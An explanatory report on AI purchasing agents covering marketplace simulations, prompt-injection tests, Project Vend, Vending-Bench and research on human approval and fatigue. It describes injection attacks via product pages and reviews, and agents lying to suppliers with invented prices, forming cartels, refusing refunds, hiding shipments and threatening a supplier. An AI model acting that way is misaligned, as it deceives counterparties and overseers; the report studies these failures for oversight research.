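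The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility, U = V × F − P. V is what the order is worth to the customer, which they set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the restaurant meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. Suppose a customer requires parking and the order's average price is $20, so V is $40. A restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $22 gives a utility of $18. One without parking that charges $17 gives −$17, because a meal that misses any requirement counts as worthless. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' utilities.

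When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the stronger models still beat a shopper who bought the cheapest matching meal without checking for things like parking. The agents had learned details from each other that the directory left out.

As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft gives the last as a fall from 1,800 units to 600. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

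Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents' habit of taking the first offer contributed to the decline. Depending on the model, agents chose the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time in the contractor market. By contrast, a business's place in the search results hardly affected the strongest models' choices. Taking the first offer hurts the customer only when a better one is still on its way, and contacting more businesses makes it more likely that a poor offer arrives first.

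When agents tend to accept the first offer they receive, the market rewards businesses for answering quickly rather than for cooking well. This looks like one of the easier problems to fix, because the marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, or the agent's software could block payment until several offers had arrived.

The researchers also let businesses lie in their descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. Other businesses tried prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant too, although a strong injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and ordinary marketing lies also increased its sales.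 These results cover only tricks that the researchers wrote in advance, and a real business could keep trying new ones until one worked.

### When sellers adapt

Unlike the restaurants in Magentic Marketplace, real sellers learn from earlier sales, so they may take back some of what agents save their customers. Huang and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, using a simulated car rental market with 200 renters and six sellers, all played by small language models.

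The sellers charged a low daily rate and made their money from two fees. One was for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter could avoid. The other was for a preselected add-on, which an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters then received an assistant. Without an assistant, renters cancelled the add-on in time on only 36% of rentals, even though they had usually read the terms. Assistants that were allowed to cancel for the renter raised this to 97%, and assistants that could only give advice raised it to 93%, so most of the benefit came from a clear plan and a reminder.

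When sellers kept their terms fixed, renters with an assistant that could cancel saved $13.70 a day. Once sellers could respond, they raised the daily rate and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from renters getting a car at all, because simulated renters without assistants often failed to finish a booking and had to pay for taxis. Real customers probably make that mistake less often, so the remaining $5 is a safer estimate of what they would save.

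Economic theory suggests that people without assistants could pay for the savings of those who have them, because they still pay the fees and now face a higher daily rate. A simpler version of the simulation, without language models, predicted that they would pay $3.60 more a day. In the full version, their spending rose by only $0.38, with a 95% range from −$0.56 to $1.32. Sellers cut the fees for everyone because they couldn't tell who had an assistant. If they could, they might keep the fees for people without one.

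### When everyone sends an agent

An agent's time costs little, so it can haggle with many sellers at once and start long before a person would bother. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of agents that begin negotiating summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. This helps if one renter does it, but if they all do, landlords get flooded with messages.

Suppose 100 people are looking for a flat and 100 flats are available. If each person contacts five landlords, the landlords receive 500 enquiries. If each person's agent contacts all 100, they receive 10,000, although there are no more flats or tenants than before. Landlords then find it harder to tell who is serious, and some may stop answering. Shahidi and colleagues compare this to hiring, where AI can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing and employers have to sort through the applications.

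One proposal is to charge agents for the traffic they cause, as some websites have begun to do. At five cents per enquiry, contacting five landlords would cost 25 cents and contacting 100 would cost $5. Even $5 is trivial for someone who really wants a flat, but the charge gives the agent a reason to be selective about which landlords it contacts.

Agents can overload a shared system even when none of them intends to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A shop selling a few hundred concert tickets could face a similar problem.

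The problem is worse when the agents tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents working on the same software project independently chose the same name for their part of the code. Buying agents that run on the same model may likewise pick the same shop at the same time. Similar selling agents may end up fixing prices, which a later section covers.

Giving each agent a different random number can help when a group tends to crowd onto the same option. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this in groups of nine agents that all had the same information. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 out of eight jobs without the numbers and 7.25 with them, while groups using Gemini improved from 5.0 to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number didn't produce this gain, so the benefit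 came from the numbers being different. Groups using Claude Haiku chose the same option whatever numbers they had.

### One agent each, or one for the group

When people buy something together, such as dinner for a group of friends, they could each send an agent or share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four settings using 2026 models and found that the shared agent usually did better for the group.

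In the setting closest to shopping, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food under a shared spending cap or booked lodgings and split the cost. One person in each group had a particular request, such as only a side dish. A single agent acting for everyone met that request about twice as often as separate agents that could message each other. Separate agents that couldn't communicate rarely met it.

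In at least 94% of completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before paying in only 47% to 67% of them. Agents also undid each other's changes. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about what somebody wanted. Another Claude model identified these claims, but the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

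Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Claude Opus 5 agents had got wrong. Without any changes, the agents got 46% right. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference.

Sharing an agent also worked better when researchers had to divide an overnight computing budget. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a shared agent achieved 64%. As groups grew from four to sixteen, many agents stopped taking part. But in a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

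These tests measured what was best for the group, which may not be best for each member. Friends ordering dinner together could reasonably share an agent, but strangers bidding for the same flat probably couldn't, because only one of them could have it and the agent would know the most each could pay.

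## How do purchasing agents fail?

Purchasing agents fail when someone deceives them, when they make mistakes on their own, and when they pursue the buyer's goal by means the buyer would reject. Suppose a buyer asks for a particular pair of headphones for under $150. One agent follows an instruction planted on a shop's page and buys a worse pair. Another orders the right pair twice. A third gets $20 off by falsely telling the seller that it has a cheaper offer.

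Complaints are a poor guide to how often agents go wrong, because the buyer will notice the second parcel but probably won't notice the planted line, and may be delighted with the discount. Controlled tests are better, and so are the records of agents that have run small shops for months, buying and reselling stock. Most consumer agents are too new, and ask for approval too often, to have a comparable record.

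### Instructions planted in a shop's pages

A language model receives the buyer's request, the assistant provider's rules and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of text. Companies train models to obey the buyer and the provider and to treat the page only as information, but the right wording on a page can still get a model to follow instructions written there. Older shopping software didn't have this problem because it copied the price from a page without interpreting the words around it. An agent has to interpret those words to find out whether a product suits the buyer.

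A prompt injection attack requires very little access. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a security test of Google's payment protocol AP2, the attacker controls only the description of their own product and has no signing keys, card details or way into the payment system. Hidden instructions in the description get the agent to rank that product first, and the agent then drafts a mandate for it. The attacker doesn't need to break the signatures, because the agent is manipulated before anyone signs.

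The attacker doesn't have to be the seller. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public contest in which people tried to hijack agents. One scenario hid the instruction in a customer review, which anyone with an account might be able to post. In another, a product page carried a fake technical note urging the agent to buy a pack of three instead of the single item the user requested. In the example shown, the agent bought the single item. The judging covered both whether the agent took the harmful action and whether it hid this from the user. An attack that also makes the agent hide the purchase does more harm, because a user who knows about an unwanted three-pack can return it.

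Planted text can also work by persuasion. *AgentLAB* (2026) put persuasive claims into the search results and product pages of a simulated shop. Agents told to save money bought at or near the lowest price without these claims, but moved towards options two to three times as expensive when the claims were added under the same instructions. In one run, the agent saw prices from $13.71 to $59.99 and paid $49.99, about 3.6 times the minimum.

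Claims like these are harder to filter out than commands. Honest sellers have no reason to give orders to an agent, but they often write that a product lasts longer than cheaper ones. The AgentLAB attacks repeated the message at several points in the search, so they show what a determined seller could do, not what an agent would encounter in an average shop.

### What defences can and can't do

How well an agent can be protected depends partly on how much the buyer leaves open. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sorts shopping requests on this basis. A request for two more of last month's T-shirt is fully specified. A request for headphones "as cheap as possible" leaves the product open. A request to read Alice's urgent email and do what she asks leaves open even the kind of action to take.

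The protection weakens as the buyer delegates more to the agent. For the T-shirts, software can fix the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text, then refuse everything else. For the headphones, it can fix the action (one purchase, one payment), but the shop's text still has to influence which pair the agent picks. For Alice's email, the agent is supposed to follow instructions from someone other than its principal, so a strict rule against that would block the task.

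*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tests agents against injected text, using shopping tasks that were refined until agents could reliably complete them in an unmodified shop. Some of these tasks allow the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommend one. People do delegate like this, but an agent swayed by a fake review may then still be following its instructions. The benchmark compares each agent's behaviour with and without the attack to measure the effect of the planted text.

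A better model also helps, as the Magentic Marketplace tests showed, but even a low failure rate can produce many bad orders when many agents visit the same page. If a line planted on a page to manipulate agents worked on one visit in 500, each buyer would face little risk, but a million visits would produce 2,000 bad orders.

### Fake shops

A fake shop can fool a purchasing agent without hiding instructions in its page. It can list the headphones the buyer wants at $89, with glowing reviews and free returns, and never ship them. A careful person who sees that price might search for the shop's name and find complaints. An agent can do this too, but only if its training or instructions lead it to. The fraudster can also test the page on the same agent the buyer uses and adjust it until the agent accepts it. The adjusted page may then work on everyone else who uses that agent.

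Payment limits give only partial protection. A token restricted to a single shop is useless if that shop is fraudulent, and a list of permitted sellers would exclude honest shops that are small and unfamiliar.

### Honest mistakes

An agent can do damage even when nobody attacks it. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, which involved simple tasks such as ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in what the paper calls a "meltdown" loop, and the models rarely recovered.

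The breakdowns are more likely to happen because an agent relies on an early mistake in later decisions than because it runs out of memory. If an agent records that a delivery has arrived when it hasn't, it may plan sales around goods it doesn't have. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but Petersson found no clear link between when agents reached that limit and when they broke down.

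An agent can place a duplicate order when it doesn't know whether the first one went through. Suppose a shop's page freezes just after the agent submits an order for $119 headphones. If the agent tries again, the buyer may pay $238, and a $150 cap on each payment won't prevent it. On an ordinary website, the agent needs to check the order history or look for a confirmation email before retrying.

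Agents can also misread what they are allowed to agree to. The best-documented examples come from a shop that Anthropic let Claude run, where the mistakes cost money.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and it dealt with customers over Anthropic's chat system. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop. They also acted as its wholesaler, though Claudius wasn't told this.

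The shop lost money. An employee had jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost, and the steepest fall in its net worth came from buying many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic lists other mistakes:

| What happened | Why it cost money |
| --- | --- |
| A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online | Claudius only promised to bear the request in mind, and missed a possible $85 profit |
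| It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero | The fridge next to it held the same drink for free |
| It gave Anthropic staff 25% off | Nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff |
| It told customers to pay into an account it had made up | Payments sent there wouldn't reach the shop |
| Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods | It gave away items ranging from crisps to a tungsten cube |

A shop that gives 25% off has to list its products at a third above cost to break even. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

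Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful goods, but it was worse at keeping track of what was real. On March 31, it invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. The threat matters more for a business than the delivery claim, because an agent could drop a good supplier over something that never happened.

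Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius had better tools and ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could compare suppliers through a web browser and collect a customer's payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so each purchase involved a person.

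Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed several things at once, so it is uncertain how much each contributed, but it considers mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. For example, Claudius had to check a new product's cost and delivery time before giving a quote. This made its quoted prices higher and delivery times longer, but also more realistic.

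Supervision by another AI agent worked less well. Anthropic appointed a "CEO", Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight lenient requests for every one it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up an item's full price. The two agents sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the weaknesses it was supposed to catch.

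Both agents also missed a legal problem. An engineer proposed fixing a price now for a large purchase of onions in January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would cover any rise in the market price, so a price of $0.80 a pound, for example, would cost it $60. A 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and the agents cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about it. Separately, when someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

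Customers kept finding new ways to fool Claudius. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a department had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected actual head of the business. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training models to be helpful, which led the agents to treat customers like friends.

Anthropic gave Wall Street Journal reporters control of Claudius so that they could test the set-ups from both phases. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated Claudius into giving away all its stock, and it went bankrupt.

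An office shop is an unusual test because ordinary customers don't spend months trying to trick a vending machine, but it is still partly realistic. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales. Agents made all the business decisions, including which suppliers to use.

### Vending-Bench

Real shops are slow to study and differ from one another, so Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives every model the same simulated business. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from one vending machine. It pays a $2 daily fee, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, and moves goods from a storeroom to the machine. Demand varies with price, weather, season and day of the week.

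Some suppliers overcharge or change the deal after quoting. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Under the agent's instructions, only its final bank balance counts. That goal is useful for comparing models but much narrower than most owners would set.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives scores as of September 24. The last column combines behaviour from solo runs and from the multi-agent version described below.

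| Model | Average final balance when playing alone | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its multi-agent games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, and refused most refunds |
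| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected price cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

These agents can run a simple business for a simulated year and make many times their starting money, which earlier models couldn't do reliably. They are still far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Because the estimate assumes a strong strategy, it doesn't show what an ordinary shopkeeper would earn.

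Agents have found it harder to make a profit outside the simulation. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI systems invent businesses and run them with real money. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had made a combined 11 sales. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totalled $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses don't yet show that the agents are bad at running them. Slashdot reports that Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September. A real business has to attract customers, whereas in the simulation they turn up at the machine anyway.

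### False quotes to suppliers

An agent that buys stock can raise its profit by lying about what other suppliers charge. Andon Labs accepts hard bargaining as normal and separates lies from mistakes, since models often misremember prices. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

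By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. It also described a relationship of about three weeks as having lasted "months".

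Claude World describes an earlier case in which Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also been ordering from competitors.

A household's agent could tell the same lie to a shop that offers to match competitors' prices. The buyer would save money and would probably never learn why. A company might mind more, because a supplier that discovers the lie may stop dealing with it. The principal-agent problem usually involves an agent that neglects its principal's interests, but here the agent pursues the principal's interest in a low price at the expense of others, such as a good reputation.

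### Refunds and price agreements

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, the agents in the July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. In the September games, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more on their own, as one would expect without competitors.

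Two profitable agents can handle refunds very differently. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that over six Arena runs, customers got back $8.54 from Opus 5 and $655 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which won anyway. At one point Opus 5 decided not to answer customers who wrote to ask for their money back, because this was cheaper and it saw no clear penalty for doing so. The agents could report misconduct to management, but the only reply was an automatic message that management might or might not act on the report.

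Agents also agreed not to undercut one another. Opus 4.6 recruited three competitors into a cartel that charged $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. GPT-5.6 Sol used an agreement to undercut its competitors. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin on each bottle for the chance to win most of the customers. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi.

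Some models recognised that price-fixing could be illegal but still considered or proposed it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that might pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate US competition law but later proposed similar arrangements.

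These results should be discounted somewhat because the models often detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 justified withholding a refund partly by saying that the customers weren't real. The instructions also make money the only goal. A real owner could forbid false claims and price agreements, and explicit rules can help. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a separate test cited by TechRepublic, telling models not to coerce anyone reduced their worst behaviour.

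The instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because models given the same goal behaved differently. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, yet lied to suppliers. Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that models may avoid the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the most harmful. A few dozen simulated games are too few to establish this, but such a tendency would be bad in a purchasing agent because its principal sees only some of what it does.

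### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

An agent with access to money must, at a minimum, stay within its authorised task. If a buyer asks it to compare three pairs of headphones, it shouldn't order a pair, however good the choice. The reports included no unauthorised purchases by GPT-6.1 Astra, so they are evidence about a general tendency, not about shopping in particular.

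The decision also shows that this tendency can get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Its planned successor still failed the company's tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

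### Which failures shrink as models improve?

Honest mistakes have decreased the most. On Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 finished its simulated year with an average of $35, less than its starting balance, while Grok 4.7 finished with $10,537. The record across all companies has risen by roughly $820 a month. Better tools account for some of the progress in real shops. Claudius could stop selling at a loss without extra intelligence once it could see what each item had cost. Mistakes caused by something the buyer never mentioned are harder to reduce.

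Agents have also become better at resisting deception, but attackers can improve too. After Claudius got better at refusing discounts, Anthropic's staff tried new tricks involving gold bars and fake elections. A provider can block each trick it discovers, and payment limits can limit the losses from those it misses, but a low failure rate against past attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones.

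Misconduct in pursuit of a goal doesn't steadily rise or fall from one model to the next. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both used deception to raise their profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less. Fable 5 returned to lying, and Opus 5.5 stopped taking part in cartels but still used false quotes. OpenAI's models became less honest, as GPT-6 Astra never lied but GPT-6 Sol did.

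Greater skill can also make this kind of misconduct harder to catch. The price list that Opus 5.5 invented covered more than a dozen products, each at 78% to 80% of the real price, which is low enough to win a discount but close enough for a supplier to believe.

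## Does asking for approval keep the buyer in control?

Approval protects the buyer mainly against problems visible on the approval screen, and only while the buyer still reads it. It will usually stop an agent from ordering two pairs of headphones instead of one, but it does little when the agent has passed over a better pair. People who face many requests also end up approving nearly all of them, so asking about fewer orders can protect the buyer better than asking about every one. Most of the evidence on this fatigue comes from people supervising coding agents, because purchasing agents are still new.

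### What the buyer can and can't see

A buyer can tell from an approval screen like ChatGPT Wallet's whether the agent chose the wrong item, went over budget or picked a shop they don't trust. The screen doesn't show which products the agent rejected, or why, so the order for the $145 headphones that earned the provider a commission would look normal. The Wallet's security check confirms who approved the order, but not whether they compared the item with other products.

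*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision on mock websites, including shops. The sites used 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are designs that trick or push users. Each of 22 people did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent and could stop it. Participants did better when supervising the agent than when working alone on ten of the patterns, and worse on two. Everyone avoided the other four either way.

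The improvement from supervising the agent depended on what people could see. When a site slipped an extra item into the basket, 70% of people working alone and 100% of those supervising the agent avoided the trick. When a site buried important information, the figures were 20% and 33%. Each percentage is based on roughly a dozen people, and supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they stopped the agent when it did something odd.

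Supervisors also looked at less of the page. One said of the products the agent hadn't clicked, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen people had to guess the agent's reasons, and one of them assumed it had picked the cheapest product. Another wanted to see the top three choices before deciding. Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmations show which options the agent considered and what it inspected.

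Extra information helps people decide, but it takes time to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from an agent doing office work, including procurement. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent was allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but it asked to send a harmless-looking file that contained the raw invoices.

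| What the volunteers saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests rejected | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The description and exact technical details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

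The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although such requests were far more common than they would be in ordinary use.

A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier test with a standard display, one person asked for garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The agent wrote in its log that all three items were in the basket, and the person believed it, but the basket held only two. An approval screen should therefore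 take its details from the shop's checkout rather than from the agent's account of what it did.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for signs that it is wrong. It can affect even the first request a buyer sees. Approval fatigue builds up over time, as people pay less attention to each new request.

The closest evidence to everyday shopping comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Among the 34 people who had to approve every action, 35% accepted $12 travel insurance that the task hadn't called for, and 32% accepted a $25 airport lounge pass. Some may have liked the idea, and nobody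 was spending their own money, but the agent still got purchases it had suggested itself approved by asking.

The best figures on approval fatigue come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users accepted 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

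The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. But the result fits how people behave when they can choose. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

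Those experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they had stopped checking each step and intervened when something went wrong. That works well in programming, where a faulty program often fails visibly and the user can restore an earlier version, but a buyer who intervenes after payment has to get the money back.

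People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced an error the standard tests didn't catch. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such errors, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence four or five out of five. They had nearly always done some extra checking, but had often checked something unrelated to the error. A buyer might similarly recheck the price and delivery date of a pair of headphones and miss that they hurt anyone who wears glasses.

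A visible failure made the participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if buyers behave the same way, they will read the next approval screen carefully after a bad order and relax again after one good order.

### Fifty purchases a month

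Suppose an agent makes 45 purchases of $20 and five of $200 each month, and 4% of the purchases in each group are wrong. If a wrong purchase is worth nothing to the buyer, the agent wastes $76 a month on average. The table compares two ways of asking for approval.

| Arrangement | Lost on $20 purchases | Lost on $200 purchases | Total lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | $36 | $40 | $76 |
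| Buyer approves all 50 and catches 30% of errors | $25 | $28 | $53 |
| Buyer approves only the five large ones and catches 80% of errors | $36 | $8 | $44 |

If the agent asks about only the large purchases, the buyer saves another $9 and is interrupted 45 fewer times. With the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 33 seconds. At that rate, the buyer spends under three minutes a month on approvals instead of about 28.

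The ranking depends on how many errors each buyer catches. A buyer who is asked to approve every purchase and catches a share c of the errors loses 76 × (1 − c) dollars. That is less than $44 once c exceeds 1 − 44/76, or about 42%. Someone who catches half the errors across all 50 purchases loses $38, so approving everything is the better choice for them if they don't mind the time. The ranking also reverses if the buyer who sees only the large purchases catches fewer than about 57% of the errors in them.

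It is uncertain whether asking less often would raise the catch rate from 30% to 80%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. In Yan's study, however, fewer requests alone didn't make people more careful. One group received ten requests instead of 18 because an AI check let the routine actions through. They approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action, though the single session may have been too short to tire anyone. Much of any increase in the catch rate would have to come from the larger sum at stake or a better screen.

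### Alternatives to approving every order

**Thresholds.** In the last row of the example, the agent uses a price threshold, making small purchases without asking and seeking approval for large ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues for asking selectively because human attention is limited, though its results come from modelling, not tests on people. Price is a crude measure of risk, so a threshold can let risky purchases through. A $15 monthly subscription costs $180 a year, while a $200 coat with free returns may cost nothing if it doesn't fit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether someone can undo them. For shopping, that would mean asking about subscriptions, final sales and unfamiliar sellers even when the price is low.

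Buyers may not set useful thresholds themselves. A third group in Yan's study chose standing rules before the day began, and 31 of 35 people chose "ask" for spending money. They then approved much of what the agent asked for. The group blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that had to approve every action, but felt no less in control. The only choices were "allow", "ask" and "never", so a rule such as "ask above $50" might have worked better.

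An agent can also ask before it has finished choosing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the checks during the task, and tasks took 13.5% less time because people caught errors before the agent had built on them. A shopping agent could show three pairs of headphones and ask which the buyer prefers, so the buyer would see some of what the final screen leaves out. But the agent would still choose which three to show, and the buyer would have to do some of the shopping.

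**Cooling-off periods.** Yan suggests, but didn't test, a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A shopping agent could hold an order for an hour and then place it unless the buyer objects. This demands less attention than approval and gives the buyer time to remember that they already own the item. But a buyer who is asleep or ignoring notifications would let every order through. Buyers can also miss out on concert tickets or a brief discount during the delay.

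**Easy reversal.** Claude Code can edit files inside a project without asking, because the user can review and undo the changes. Free returns similarly let a buyer undo a purchase, and they let the buyer judge the headphones by wearing them instead of reading about them. Returns don't suit food, travel or a report the buyer has already read, and many people won't bother to return a $20 mistake. They also depend on the buyer noticing a problem. The people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't, and someone who likes their $145 headphones has no reason to send them back.

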